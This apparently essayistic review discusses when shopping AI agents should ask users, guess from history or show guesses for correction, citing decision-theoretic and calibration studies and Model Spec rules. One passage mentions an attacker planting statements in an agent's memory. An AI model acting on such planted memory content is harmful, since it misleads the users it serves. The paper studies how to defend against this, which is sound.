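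CoShop probably understates how useful direct questions are. Saracay and colleagues inferred each feature's type from the person's past purchases and ratings, by comparing how often the person chose a value with how common that value was in the catalogue. This method classified a book's author as a credence feature for all 100 readers, although many readers could name a favourite author if asked. The test also counts a sweater nearly identical to the target as a failure. One result does support involving the user. When simulated users had complete product descriptions and full knowledge of their own preferences, they picked the target from the agent's five items more often than the agent had ranked it first.

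### When the question shapes the answer

CoPref users discover preferences that the test has already fixed. Older research in psychology suggests that real preferences can be less definite. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people gave conflicting answers to equivalent questions. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
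- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first put a higher price on the second. People who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Economists, some hoping to discredit the result, repeated the experiments with better incentives and tighter controls and kept finding it.

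In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. Similarly, a runner might pick the better-cushioned of two pairs of shoes when an agent shows both, but, if asked what the extra cushioning is worth, name less than the difference in price.

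The agent's choice of question may help produce the user's answer, which weakens the claim that the answer carries the user's authority. An agent can also phrase a question to steer people on purpose. Sunstein describes a study of flu vaccination in which more people chose the jab when the alternative was worded as accepting a higher risk of flu and giving up $50. A shop's agent could likewise ask a runner whether they want the cushioned shoes or would rather risk an injury. Slovic reports a similar worry about medical consent from the philosopher MacLean, who thought that if doctors help construct their patients' preferences by informing them, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

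Slovic expects people to construct their preferences mainly when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. A person's shoe size depends on their feet, not on how a question is worded.

### Showing and explaining before asking

Defenders of asking can reply that the agent should teach first. It might show the runner two real pairs of shoes that differ mainly in cushioning, explain heel-to-toe drop in a sentence, and then ask what they prefer. Because people differ in what they know, it can offer "show me examples" and "explain this" next to the possible answers, much as the sweater study did, along with "you decide". To avoid steering the runner, it should give each pair's drawbacks as well as its advantages.

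CoShop offers some evidence that teaching users about the options helps. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' sketchy descriptions of example items with full ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's simulated users formed preferences about 61% of the features instead of 44%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. But real shoppers would skim, unlike simulated users, which take in every feature they read about, so an agent that teaches real people has to pick out the few features that distinguish the remaining options.

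If people construct preferences as they choose, their past choices are also a weaker guide to what they want. A runner who has never heard of shoe widths may have ordered the standard width ten times only because the shop offered it, and an agent that learns from those orders will keep ordering it. In CoShop, access to the user's history did not help the two models that received it. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, succeeded 24% of the time with the history and 36% without it.

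Slovic mentions two studies in which the gamblers' inconsistency finally disappeared. Both used markets with repeated decisions, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has bought and worn running shoes in the same size for years has chosen under fairly similar conditions, so the agent can still infer size 42. A road runner buying trail shoes for the first time has no such history with them, so the agent would do better to show a few pairs, explain the grip and ask.

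## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

An agent that infers every detail from the user's history will sometimes make serious mistakes, but asking about everything wastes the user's time on choices that hardly matter. The middle position is to decide detail by detail, weighing the harm a wrong guess would do on average against the interruption of a question. When buying running shoes, for example, the agent might ask about size but not colour, even if it is equally unsure of both, because the wrong size would be a worse mistake.

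### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz worked out this comparison for LookOut, the Microsoft scheduling system. Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as making an appointment. If a system can only act or do nothing, there are four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. With A for acting and G for the user having the goal, the expected utilities are:

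- acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)
- doing nothing: p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

These are two straight lines when plotted against p. They cross at a threshold, and the system should act when p is above it. Asking adds a third line. A needless question is usually better than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is usually slightly worse than just doing it. Asking is therefore often best when p is between a lower threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

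Suppose an agent works out that a runner's shoes are nearly worn out, and considers ordering a new pair without a request. The utilities might be:

| | The runner wants new shoes | The runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Order them | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, the agent should do nothing if p is below 0.17, ask if p is between 0.17 and 0.875, and order the shoes if p is above 0.875. If it couldn't ask, it should order them whenever p is above 0.57.

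Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Doing nothing does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. If questions are annoying enough, asking is never the best option. For example, if asking had utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in the table above, the agent should go straight from doing nothing to ordering at 0.57. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a more general framework, also does not assume that asking always falls between doing nothing and acting.

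LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. A shopping agent could offer the same control to someone who wants fewer questions.

### When a question pays for itself

Once the runner has asked for shoes, doing nothing is no longer a sensible option, and the comparison becomes simpler. Let p now be the probability that the agent's best guess about a detail is right. If the agent guesses, the user loses (1 − p) × error cost on average. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the user loses only the question cost. The agent should therefore ask when:

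(1 − p) × error cost > question cost

Counting the runner's ten past orders equally gave a probability of 0.75 for size 42. Suppose a wrong size costs the runner $15 in postage, time and delay, and answering a question takes effort worth $1. A guess then loses $3.75 on average, which is more than $1, so the agent should ask. If a wrong colour costs only $2, a guess with the same 0.75 probability of being right loses $0.50 on average, so the agent should guess.

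| Detail | Chance the guess is right | Error cost | Average loss from guessing | Ask for $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, ten orders counted equally | 0.75 | $15 | $3.75 | Yes |
| Size, two 43s dropped as gifts | 0.90 | $15 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Size, twenty orders, all in 42 | 0.95 | $15 | $0.68 | No |
| The same, just before a race | 0.95 | $60 | $2.73 | Yes |
| Colour | 0.75 | $2 | $0.50 | No |

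The amounts are illustrative, since both costs vary between people and purchases, but the table shows why one confidence threshold won't work for every detail. With these amounts, the agent should ask about size unless it is more than 93% sure, and about colour unless it is more than 50% sure. An 80% threshold for both would produce too many questions about colour and too few about size.

The calculation can change if the agent keeps the answer. If the runner's favourite colour will hold for the next five pairs, one question is worth asking because it avoids five average losses of $0.50, or $2.50 in all. The calculation can also change if the agent is going to ask about size anyway, because adding colour to the same message may cost the runner only a few cents more. But a bundled question may take more effort to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) includes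 whether a question asks for a single thing among its criteria for scoring that effort.

Sometimes the agent can search the records further instead of guessing or asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for a missing requirement or ask a person who may be busy. If the agent lacks only that requirement, its best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. While it waits for a reply, another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by the cost of the answer and the wait, exceeds the cost of the search. So if there is a 10% chance that an old return form gives the runner's width, and an answer and the wait for it would cost $1.50, the agent should spend up to 15 cents looking for the form.

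Under this rule, a question's only value is the information it brings. People who think a purchase needs the user's authorization would object that the rule ignores whether the user has given it. They could count the lack of authorization as another drawback of guessing, and the agent would then ask more often.

### When the answer may be wrong

The runner may misremember their size or give a British size where the shop expects a European one. If answers are wrong with probability ε, asking costs the user ε × error cost on top of the question cost. The condition for asking becomes:

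1 − p > question cost / error cost + ε

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a different problem. When a statement contradicts a preference in the agent's memory, the agent has to judge whether the user has changed their mind or an attacker has planted the statement. If the penalty for misjudging is set at 1, the agent should ask when its chance of misjudging exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answers.

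For the runner's size, the question cost divided by the error cost is 1/15, or about 0.07. If 5% of answers are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.12, well below the 0.25 chance that the guess is wrong, so the agent should still ask. If 20% of answers are wrong, the agent should guess, because asking would cost $4 on average ($1 for the question and $3 for wrong answers) and guessing would cost $3.75.

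The theorem covers agents that always follow the user's answer. An agent can also weigh the answer against the history. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the runner says "43". Given the earlier orders, 42 is still the more likely size, at 56%. The agent should therefore order 42 whatever the runner says, so it has no reason to ask. An error rate of 30% is probably far too high for shoe sizes, but it may not be for details the user has never thought about. Hossain and colleagues assume an error rate instead of measuring one, and they caution that their theorem is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

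### The value of information

The ask-or-act rule is a special case of the value of information, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general version to language model agents. Let θ stand for what the user might want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for how good action a is if the user wants θ. The expected result of acting now is

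V(b) = the maximum over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ

If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its probabilities change from b to b_y. The value of the question is the average result after hearing the answer, minus the result of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over y

The agent calculates this for several questions and subtracts the penalty for asking from each to get a score. It asks the question with the highest score if that score is above zero, and otherwise acts without asking.

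The general formula also applies to questions that settle a detail only indirectly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shoes are for the runner, who takes a 42 with probability 0.8. If they are for the runner's brother, 42 is right with probability 0.3, and 44, the best guess, with probability 0.4. Overall, 42 is right with probability 0.75, as before, and guessing it loses $3.75 on average. If the agent asks who the shoes are for and the runner says "for me", it orders 42, as it would have done anyway. If the runner says "for my brother", it switches to 44, and the average loss falls from $10.50 to $9. The chance of that second answer is only one in ten, so the question is worth 15 cents, while a reliable answer to "Which size should I order?" is worth the full $3.75.

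A fact can affect the outcome without being worth a question. In one planning problem from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. The day's price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing the price. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about it.

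Dong and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure that needs no extra training:

1. A language model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and estimates the probabilities again as if it had heard that answer.
4. The program works out the value of each question and subtracts the cost. If the best question is worth asking, the agent asks it, updates its probabilities with the real answer and starts again. If not, it acts.

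The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose main use is to show what to ask next. The answer to one question can also change the value of another. In a ride-planning problem from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the agent knew the day's other facts. One vehicle's early return mattered a great deal at first but hardly at all once the agent knew the other facts.

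### What happened when agents used it

Dong and colleagues tried the procedure on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to guess an animal from a set of 100 by asking yes-or-no questions. In the second, it had to diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient had, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the third, it saw which of three flights a user had chosen in each of five rounds and had to predict the choice in a sixth. The fourth was WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the researchers removed details such as size, colour and brand from the requests.

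They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever they thought it necessary, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. By their count, the procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This matters because, to tune an alternative, a designer has to choose a new threshold or number of questions for each task and penalty for asking, whereas the procedure requires only the penalty.

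The animal and medical tasks show how the stakes affect the number of questions. In one animal game, the agent correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have asked seventeen questions to reach the same answer. In a medical case, the same threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions, when it was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis. The agent continued because the value of another question was still high enough, and by the thirteenth question it had switched to the right diagnosis.

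The two acknowledged losses came when Dong and colleagues varied the question cost on the animal and medical tasks, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. The scores are what the agent earned minus the cost of its questions:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
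| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the procedure did worse than an agent that never asked. With accurate probabilities, it should do at least as well on average, because it asks only when it expects to gain, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. The exact scores are uncertain, since the appendix gives 7.38 instead of 8.64 for the same model and tasks at the lowest cost.

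In the flight task, the closest to a shopping agent with a user's history, a few well-chosen questions roughly doubled the average reward. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.17 when it relied only on the user's five earlier choices. With the procedure, it asked 1.5 questions on average and its reward rose to 0.36, the same as when it always asked four. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 0.16 to 0.30 with an average of 1.6 questions, but reached only 0.21 when it always asked four.

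The gains in WebShop were smaller. GPT-4.1's purchases scored 0.54 out of 1 for matching the intended product when it asked no questions, and 0.63 when it asked roughly three. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the procedure did no better than a well-tuned confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.05, its net score was 0.52, slightly worse than buying without asking. This is one of a few narrow losses in the appendix that don't fit the count of 18 out of 20.

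GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash are well behind today's models, but results from newer models are inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues adapted the procedure for eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, and tested it on customer service and on shopping requests with missing details. Agents that could ask freely scored 49.4 out of 100, with a user-attention burden of 29.5. Agents using the adapted procedure did worse on both measures, scoring 47.4 with a burden of 30.7. Limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the burden to 13.7 but also lowered the score to 44.7.

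One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues' version estimates how much the agent would learn about the user's needs, not how much the result would improve. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the version that tried to learn as much as possible gave answers of similar quality but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions.

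The paper's own system, REVOIR, uses the expected improvement to decide when to ask. In simulated cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked, but only when its prompt contained examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it roughly matched that agent while asking about an eleventh as many questions.

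Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated user correct the agent's answer to a factual question. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because it could answer and learn from the correction. This fits the ask-or-act rule, since correcting an answer with one message is much less trouble than returning a pair of shoes.

Models do not seem to make these calculations well by themselves. GPT-5.4-mini generally asked fewer questions when given more time to reason, and its answers showed little consistent improvement. Tang and colleagues tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, pairing facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

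### Where the probabilities and costs come from

The rule can fail badly if the agent's confidence is wrong. Suppose an agent guesses shoe sizes correctly 75% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95%. It calculates an average loss from guessing of $0.75, less than the $1 cost of asking, so it orders the shoes. The true average loss is $3.75. A badly calibrated agent can therefore skip the questions it most needs to ask, even though its calculation looks reasonable. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases.

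Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) show in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that designers can correct much of this error. They had a model state its confidence in its answers to factual questions and found an average gap of 0.618 between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used questions with known answers to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence, and replaced the stated confidence with those rates, which reduced the gap to 0.029.

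The researchers also tested whether a model could use good probabilities. In their puzzle, one of several boxes held a prize, and the model could either commit to a box or check one first, which reduced the prize's value. The best policy is to commit when the probability that a box holds the prize is higher than the fraction of the prize's value that would remain after another check. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow this policy when given the probabilities, but getting those probabilities is harder.

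A shop could correct its agent's confidence in a similar way, by comparing the sizes the agent guessed with the shoes customers later returned. This would miss some errors, because people sometimes keep shoes that are a little too tight. It would also need data from many customers.

The question cost is even harder to estimate. Dong and colleagues assumed the same cost for every question, however difficult it was and however many the user had already answered, which they call a first approximation. Whoever sets this cost largely decides how often the agent asks. If the right cost for a question about the runner's size is $1, an agent that assumes $4 will never ask it.

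### Who pays when the agent doesn't ask

Even with the right probabilities and utilities, the rule maximizes an average, which can be high even when some users do badly every time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan make this objection in *When to Ask a Question*. In their model, each user prefers either option 0 or option 1 on each of n features. Users in one group start out preferring 0 on every feature, and users in the other start out preferring 1. Each preference then flips with a small probability, the noise rate. The agent is given each group's share of users and the noise rate, but not the user's group.

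The agent asks about k features and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is:

U = n − k − B

One question therefore reduces the user's utility as much as one wrong feature. To maximize average utility, the agent should infer the user's probable group and fill in the remaining features to suit it.

Suppose there are ten features, 10% noise and a majority group with 90% of users. An agent that asks nothing gives everyone what the majority usually wants. On average, majority users get one wrong feature and a utility of 9, while minority users get nine wrong features and a utility of 1. The average utility across all users is 8.2.

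Suppose the agent asks about one feature. In this example, a user who gives the unusual answer is equally likely to be a minority user or a majority user with one odd taste, so using the answer to guess the other nine features doesn't raise the average score. Asking incurs a one-point penalty and settles only one feature, which the agent would have guessed correctly 82% of the time anyway. The average falls to 7.38, so an agent that follows a rule based on the average would not ask.

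But if the agent treats everyone who gives the unusual answer as a minority user, the result is very different for the two groups:

| Questions asked | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.20 |
| One, with the agent following the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Two, with the agent choosing the more likely group | 7.14 | 5.98 | 7.02 |

Asking one question gives both groups the same result, but each majority user loses 1.62 points while each minority user gains 6.38. Since there are nine majority users for every minority user, the majority's losses add up to more than the minority's gains. The average is therefore higher without the question, even though each minority user is left with nine wrong features out of ten.

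Park and colleagues therefore consider other ways of adding up utilities. They use a standard measure of social welfare, in which a parameter γ sets how much inequality matters:

W = the sum over users of U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), averaged over the possible outcomes

When γ is 0, this is ordinary total utility. As γ rises, improvements for people with low utility count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off count. (At γ = 1 the formula needs a special form, which amounts to multiplying the utilities together.)

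They tested the idea on data from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. Each person's top two counted as liked and the other eight as not liked, and the agent had to work out all ten preferences. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points, less than a third of the penalty for a wrong guess. When only the average mattered, the best number of questions was four. It rose to nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10, where the agent asked about every kind of sushi.

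Caring more about inequality does not always mean asking more questions. In the two-group model with equal groups, 25 features and 10% noise, the best number of questions rises from four to six as γ goes from 2 to 5, then falls to two at γ = 10. Questions also lower the utility of the worst-off users, and with any noise a few people's preferences will match neither group. In this model, asking about everything would leave everyone with a utility of zero, because each question lowers utility by as much as the error it prevents. In the sushi example, asking about all ten kinds takes away only three points and leaves everyone with seven, which helps explain why the best number of questions kept rising there.

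The model is deliberately simple. Real preferences don't fall into two opposite groups, and people differ in how much they mind a question. The model also leaves out the individual user's history. That is a large omission for a shopping agent, because past orders can reveal a minority need, such as wide shoes, without the agent having to ask.

History is less reliable for new customers and for anyone whose order differs from their earlier ones. Suppose one in ten of a runner's orders is for a brother with larger feet. An agent that goes by the average won't ask, and will get the brother's size wrong, whenever a question is more than a tenth as bad as a wrong pair.

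## The case for guessing openly and letting the user correct the guess

Guessing is less risky if the user sees the guess before the agent acts on it. A runner may lose $15 if shoes arrive in the wrong size, but can correct the size in a few seconds if the agent first shows it next to a "change" button. Supporters of this approach want the agent to fill in details from the user's history, show each guess and its source, and then either wait for approval or make the choice easy to reverse.

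For the running shoes, the agent might write: "Size 42, as in eight of your last ten orders, though the latest two were 43. Black and standard width, like your last pair. $120, arriving Thursday at your home address." Including the order history helps the runner judge the guess. They might accept "size 42" alone out of habit, but seeing that the last two pairs were 43 may remind them why they changed. The address may also remind them that the shoes are for their brother, even if the agent never considered this.

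### Why checking can take less effort than answering

Checking a filled-in order takes less effort than answering open questions, because the user only has to notice what is wrong instead of remembering or working out each answer and typing it. Suppose an order has six open details and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others. If the agent asked about everything, the user would have to give six answers. If it guessed instead, the user would have to make 0.6 corrections on average, and 53% of the time there would be nothing to correct.

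A complete order also shows how the details affect one another. A runner might separately agree to extra cushioning and fast delivery, then change their mind when they see that the two together bring the price to $160.

But reading takes effort too, and people miss mistakes. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, c the cost of reading it, d the probability that the user notices a wrong guess, f the cost of correcting it, and E the error cost if nobody does. The average loss from showing a guess is then:

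c + (1 − p) × [d × f + (1 − d) × E]

Suppose reading the line about size costs the runner $0.25, correcting it costs $1, and receiving the wrong size costs $15. Answering a question still costs $1.

| What the agent does | Average loss if it is 75% sure | Average loss if it is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the guess, and the runner catches every error | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Shows the guess, and the runner catches 90% of errors | $0.85 | $0.37 |
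| Shows the guess, and the runner catches half | $2.25 | $0.65 |
| Shows the guess, and the runner catches none | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Asks for the size | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Guesses without showing | $3.75 | $0.75 |

If the agent is 75% sure of the size, the runner would have to catch at least 86% of wrong sizes for showing the guess to be better than asking. If it is 95% sure, showing the guess is better than asking even if the runner catches very few errors, and better than a hidden guess if the runner catches more than 36% of them. With these illustrative costs, an agent should show the guesses it is fairly sure of and ask about the doubtful ones.

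Some guesses are also hard for users to check. A new runner who doesn't know what heel-to-toe drop they need is unlikely to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong one. The agent would have to explain what the feature does, just as it would before asking about it.

### Four ways to show a guess

Designs differ in when the user sees the guess and in what happens if the user does nothing.

| Design | With the running shoes | If the runner does nothing |
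|---|---|---|
| Visible default | The agent writes "Searching in size 42, your usual size" and carries on | The agent keeps searching in 42 |
| Draft cart | The agent puts a pair in the cart and leaves it there | Nobody buys the shoes |
| Required confirmation | The agent stops before paying and asks the runner to approve the order | The agent doesn't pay |
| Cancellation period | The agent orders the pair and gives the runner two hours to cancel | The shoes arrive |

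A *visible default* interrupts the user least, but it settles only which size to buy. The agent still needs one of the other designs when it is time to pay.

A *draft cart* lets the runner review the order when it suits them, and a mistake does little harm until they check out. But they may forget about the cart and, if the race is next Sunday, not have the shoes in time.

With a *required confirmation*, the agent asks for a response, so the runner is less likely to forget the order. Their approval also authorizes a specific pair at a specific price. But the agent has to interrupt the runner for every purchase, and someone who receives many requests may start approving them without reading them.

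A *cancellation period* lets the agent finish the errand unless the user objects. This suits cheap, repeated purchases such as dog food, but it helps only with mistakes the user can notice in time. The runner can spot the wrong colour or address within two hours, but will not discover that the shoes pinch until trying them on. That kind of mistake requires free returns, which still take days.

### Letting the user correct preferences before the search

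Shopping Companion, the Alibaba agent, searches the user's past conversations and then the product catalogue. Yu and colleagues let the user intervene between the two searches. The agent lists the preferences it found, with the memories that support them, and asks whether the list is accurate and sufficient. After searching the catalogue, it recommends a product and leaves the purchase to the user.

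If the agent states its guess about a runner's size before it searches, the runner can correct it then. A runner who notices the wrong size only in a draft cart may have to wait while the agent searches again.

Yu and colleagues tested the design on shopping requests that said little more than what kind of product the user wanted. The catalogue held over 1.2 million real products. Half of the requests were for a single product, and half for a bundle that had to come from one shop and fit a voucher and a budget. Language models wrote conversations that revealed the user's preferences, and the researchers mixed these with unrelated conversations. The resulting histories averaged 56 conversations and about 106,000 tokens. Single-product requests involved an average of 2.1 preferences, and bundle requests 5.6.

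One experiment measured the value of corrections by running an agent based on GPT-5 on 200 requests. After the agent listed the user's preferences, a simulated user gave no correction, said only whether the list contained errors or omissions, or named the wrong or missing preferences without giving the right values.

| How the agent worked | Success with single products | Success with bundles | Average |
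|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one stage | 73% | 32% | 52.5% |
| Two stages, no correction | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| Two stages, told whether the list was wrong | 78% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Two stages, told which preferences were wrong | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
| Given the relevant conversations at the start | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

Separating the stages raised the average by 12 points, even when nobody corrected the list. The more specific corrections added another 5.5 points, or 11 of the 200 requests, which is modest evidence for letting users intervene. The test may have underestimated the benefit, because a real runner could say "43", which would help the agent more than hearing that the size was wrong. It may also have overestimated the benefit, because the simulated user compared every list with the correct answers, and real people may not read so carefully.

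The results also show that an early check can't catch some errors. Of 69 failed runs by the GPT-5 agent, 14 went wrong while it was working out the user's preferences. In 27 others, it claimed that a product had a feature without opening the product's details, usually because the title seemed to suggest it. A runner could approve "wide fit" and still be offered a pair the agent only assumed was wide. A second check before payment might catch this, but only if the agent showed the width from the product page instead of repeating its assumption.

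### Training a small model to do both stages

GPT-5 is well behind today's models, but Yu and colleagues also found that a much smaller model could learn the task. They first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, to imitate 2,948 steps from successful runs by GPT-4.1. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for good results.

Each stage had its own reward. In the first, the model earned points for staying relevant to the request and for finding the user's preferences. For a single product with F preferences, the reward was

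(q + m) / (1 + F)

where q was 1 if the response was relevant and 0 otherwise, and m was the number of preferences found. A model that found one of two preferences would score 2/3. In the second stage, it earned points for recommending a valid, relevant product with the right features and, for bundles, for including the right number of products and staying within the budget. A further reward scored each use of a search or viewing tool, which helped the model learn which steps had been useful. A small reward for correct formatting completed the total.

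| Model | Success with single products | Success with bundles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 44% | 6% | 25.0% |
| After imitation | 72% | 31% | 51.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on results | 81% | 38% | 59.5% |
| With rewards for tool use as well | 84% | 43% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |

The trained model did better than GPT-5 on single products, worse on bundles, and nearly as well overall. A shop could therefore run this kind of agent without a very large model.

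However, the training wasn't designed around a person who has to check the list. The simulated user never gave corrections, so the model had no practice responding to them. The first-stage reward also had no penalty for listing preferences the user didn't have, so a model can earn a high score with a long list that a real user would find tedious to check.

Omissions are another problem. The trained model found 90% of the preferences for single products but only 55% for bundles. A runner who reads "size 42, black, cushioned" can easily change the size but may not notice that "wide" is missing, because nothing on the screen mentions width.

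### What Amazon's assistant does before it pays

Amazon blocks some outside shopping agents, but its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can use a customer's order history. Amazon says in a description updated on October 29, 2026 that the assistant uses different forms of approval for different tasks.

For repeat purchases, the assistant mostly chooses the products and puts them in a cart for the customer to review and check out. If a customer asks for their favourite protein bars, it searches their past orders and adds the bars to the cart. It can also reorder last year's school supplies and suggest alternatives if something is unavailable. With *Scheduled Actions*, a customer can have it add pet food or children's snacks to the cart every month.

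It can also buy without a final review if the customer has set a condition in advance. For example, a customer might tell it to buy a particular T-shirt when the price falls to $15. The assistant watches the price and buys the shirt with the customer's default payment method. The customer has approved the product and the price, so the assistant infers much less than it would from "order me new running shoes". But the approval can go out of date. If the price takes four months to fall, the customer may have already bought a similar shirt elsewhere.

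Amazon customers can tap a "Buy For Me" button for some products from other stores, and Amazon completes the purchase on the other store's site using the payment and delivery details it has on file. The tap authorizes the purchase, and the stored details serve as defaults. Some of Amazon's product pages also give customers part of the reasoning behind a recommendation by explaining why an item might suit their shopping preferences.

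Amazon's assistant is closest to guessing openly. It uses history to prepare a purchase and usually leaves the last step to the customer. If the runner said "add my usual running shoes to my cart," the assistant would probably add a pair in a familiar size, which the runner could check before paying. This does little to protect customers who check out without looking, and the cart alone doesn't show why the assistant chose one size over another.

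### OpenAI's rules on assumptions and questions

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published with the revision of October 29, 2026, explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand what people intend in situations their instructions don't cover.

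OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and other context. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

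Preferences inferred from context must also never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of authority. If the runner says "get me a 43 this time", the agent should order a 43, even though eight earlier orders were in size 42.

These rules combine open guessing with asking when the answer is worth the interruption. They rule out a hidden guess about an uncertain detail where a mistake would do harm, but they don't settle whether the agent should state "size 42" or ask for the size. The bill example helps little with that choice because almost anyone would want the agent to ask about changed bank details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases.

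Mowshowitz also quotes a passage on choices that people might regret, such as sending an angry e-mail. A model can help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. The same principle would support asking the runner to confirm a purchase, however sure the agent is that they would approve.

In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) advised models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions as appropriate. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

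OpenAI's advice to developers leans further towards acting. *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to its latest models, suggests a prompt that tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. Another prompt tells it to stop for clarification only if the task changes significantly, the model is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. The guide explains that GPT-6.2 Astra may otherwise propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, so too many requests for approval can evidently be a problem too.

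Under this advice, a shopping agent could assume size 42 while it searches, because it can easily change the size later. Payment is harder to classify because it is close to reversible when the runner can cancel the order for free, but not when the shop won't take back a personalized pair. A developer would have to decide which purchases need approval.

According to the guide, the model can also send the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, if the developer provides a suitable tool. The agent could ask who the shoes are for and compare delivery times while it waits.

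An agent may not behave this way in practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### When people approve without reading

The main objection to open guessing is that it relies on people to check the guess, and people tend to keep whatever someone else has filled in. Sunstein's organ donation figures show how large this effect can be. Most employees in his British savings example did abandon a default that didn't suit them, but they had a year to do it and saw the default's effect in their pay, while a runner may spend a few seconds checking an order.

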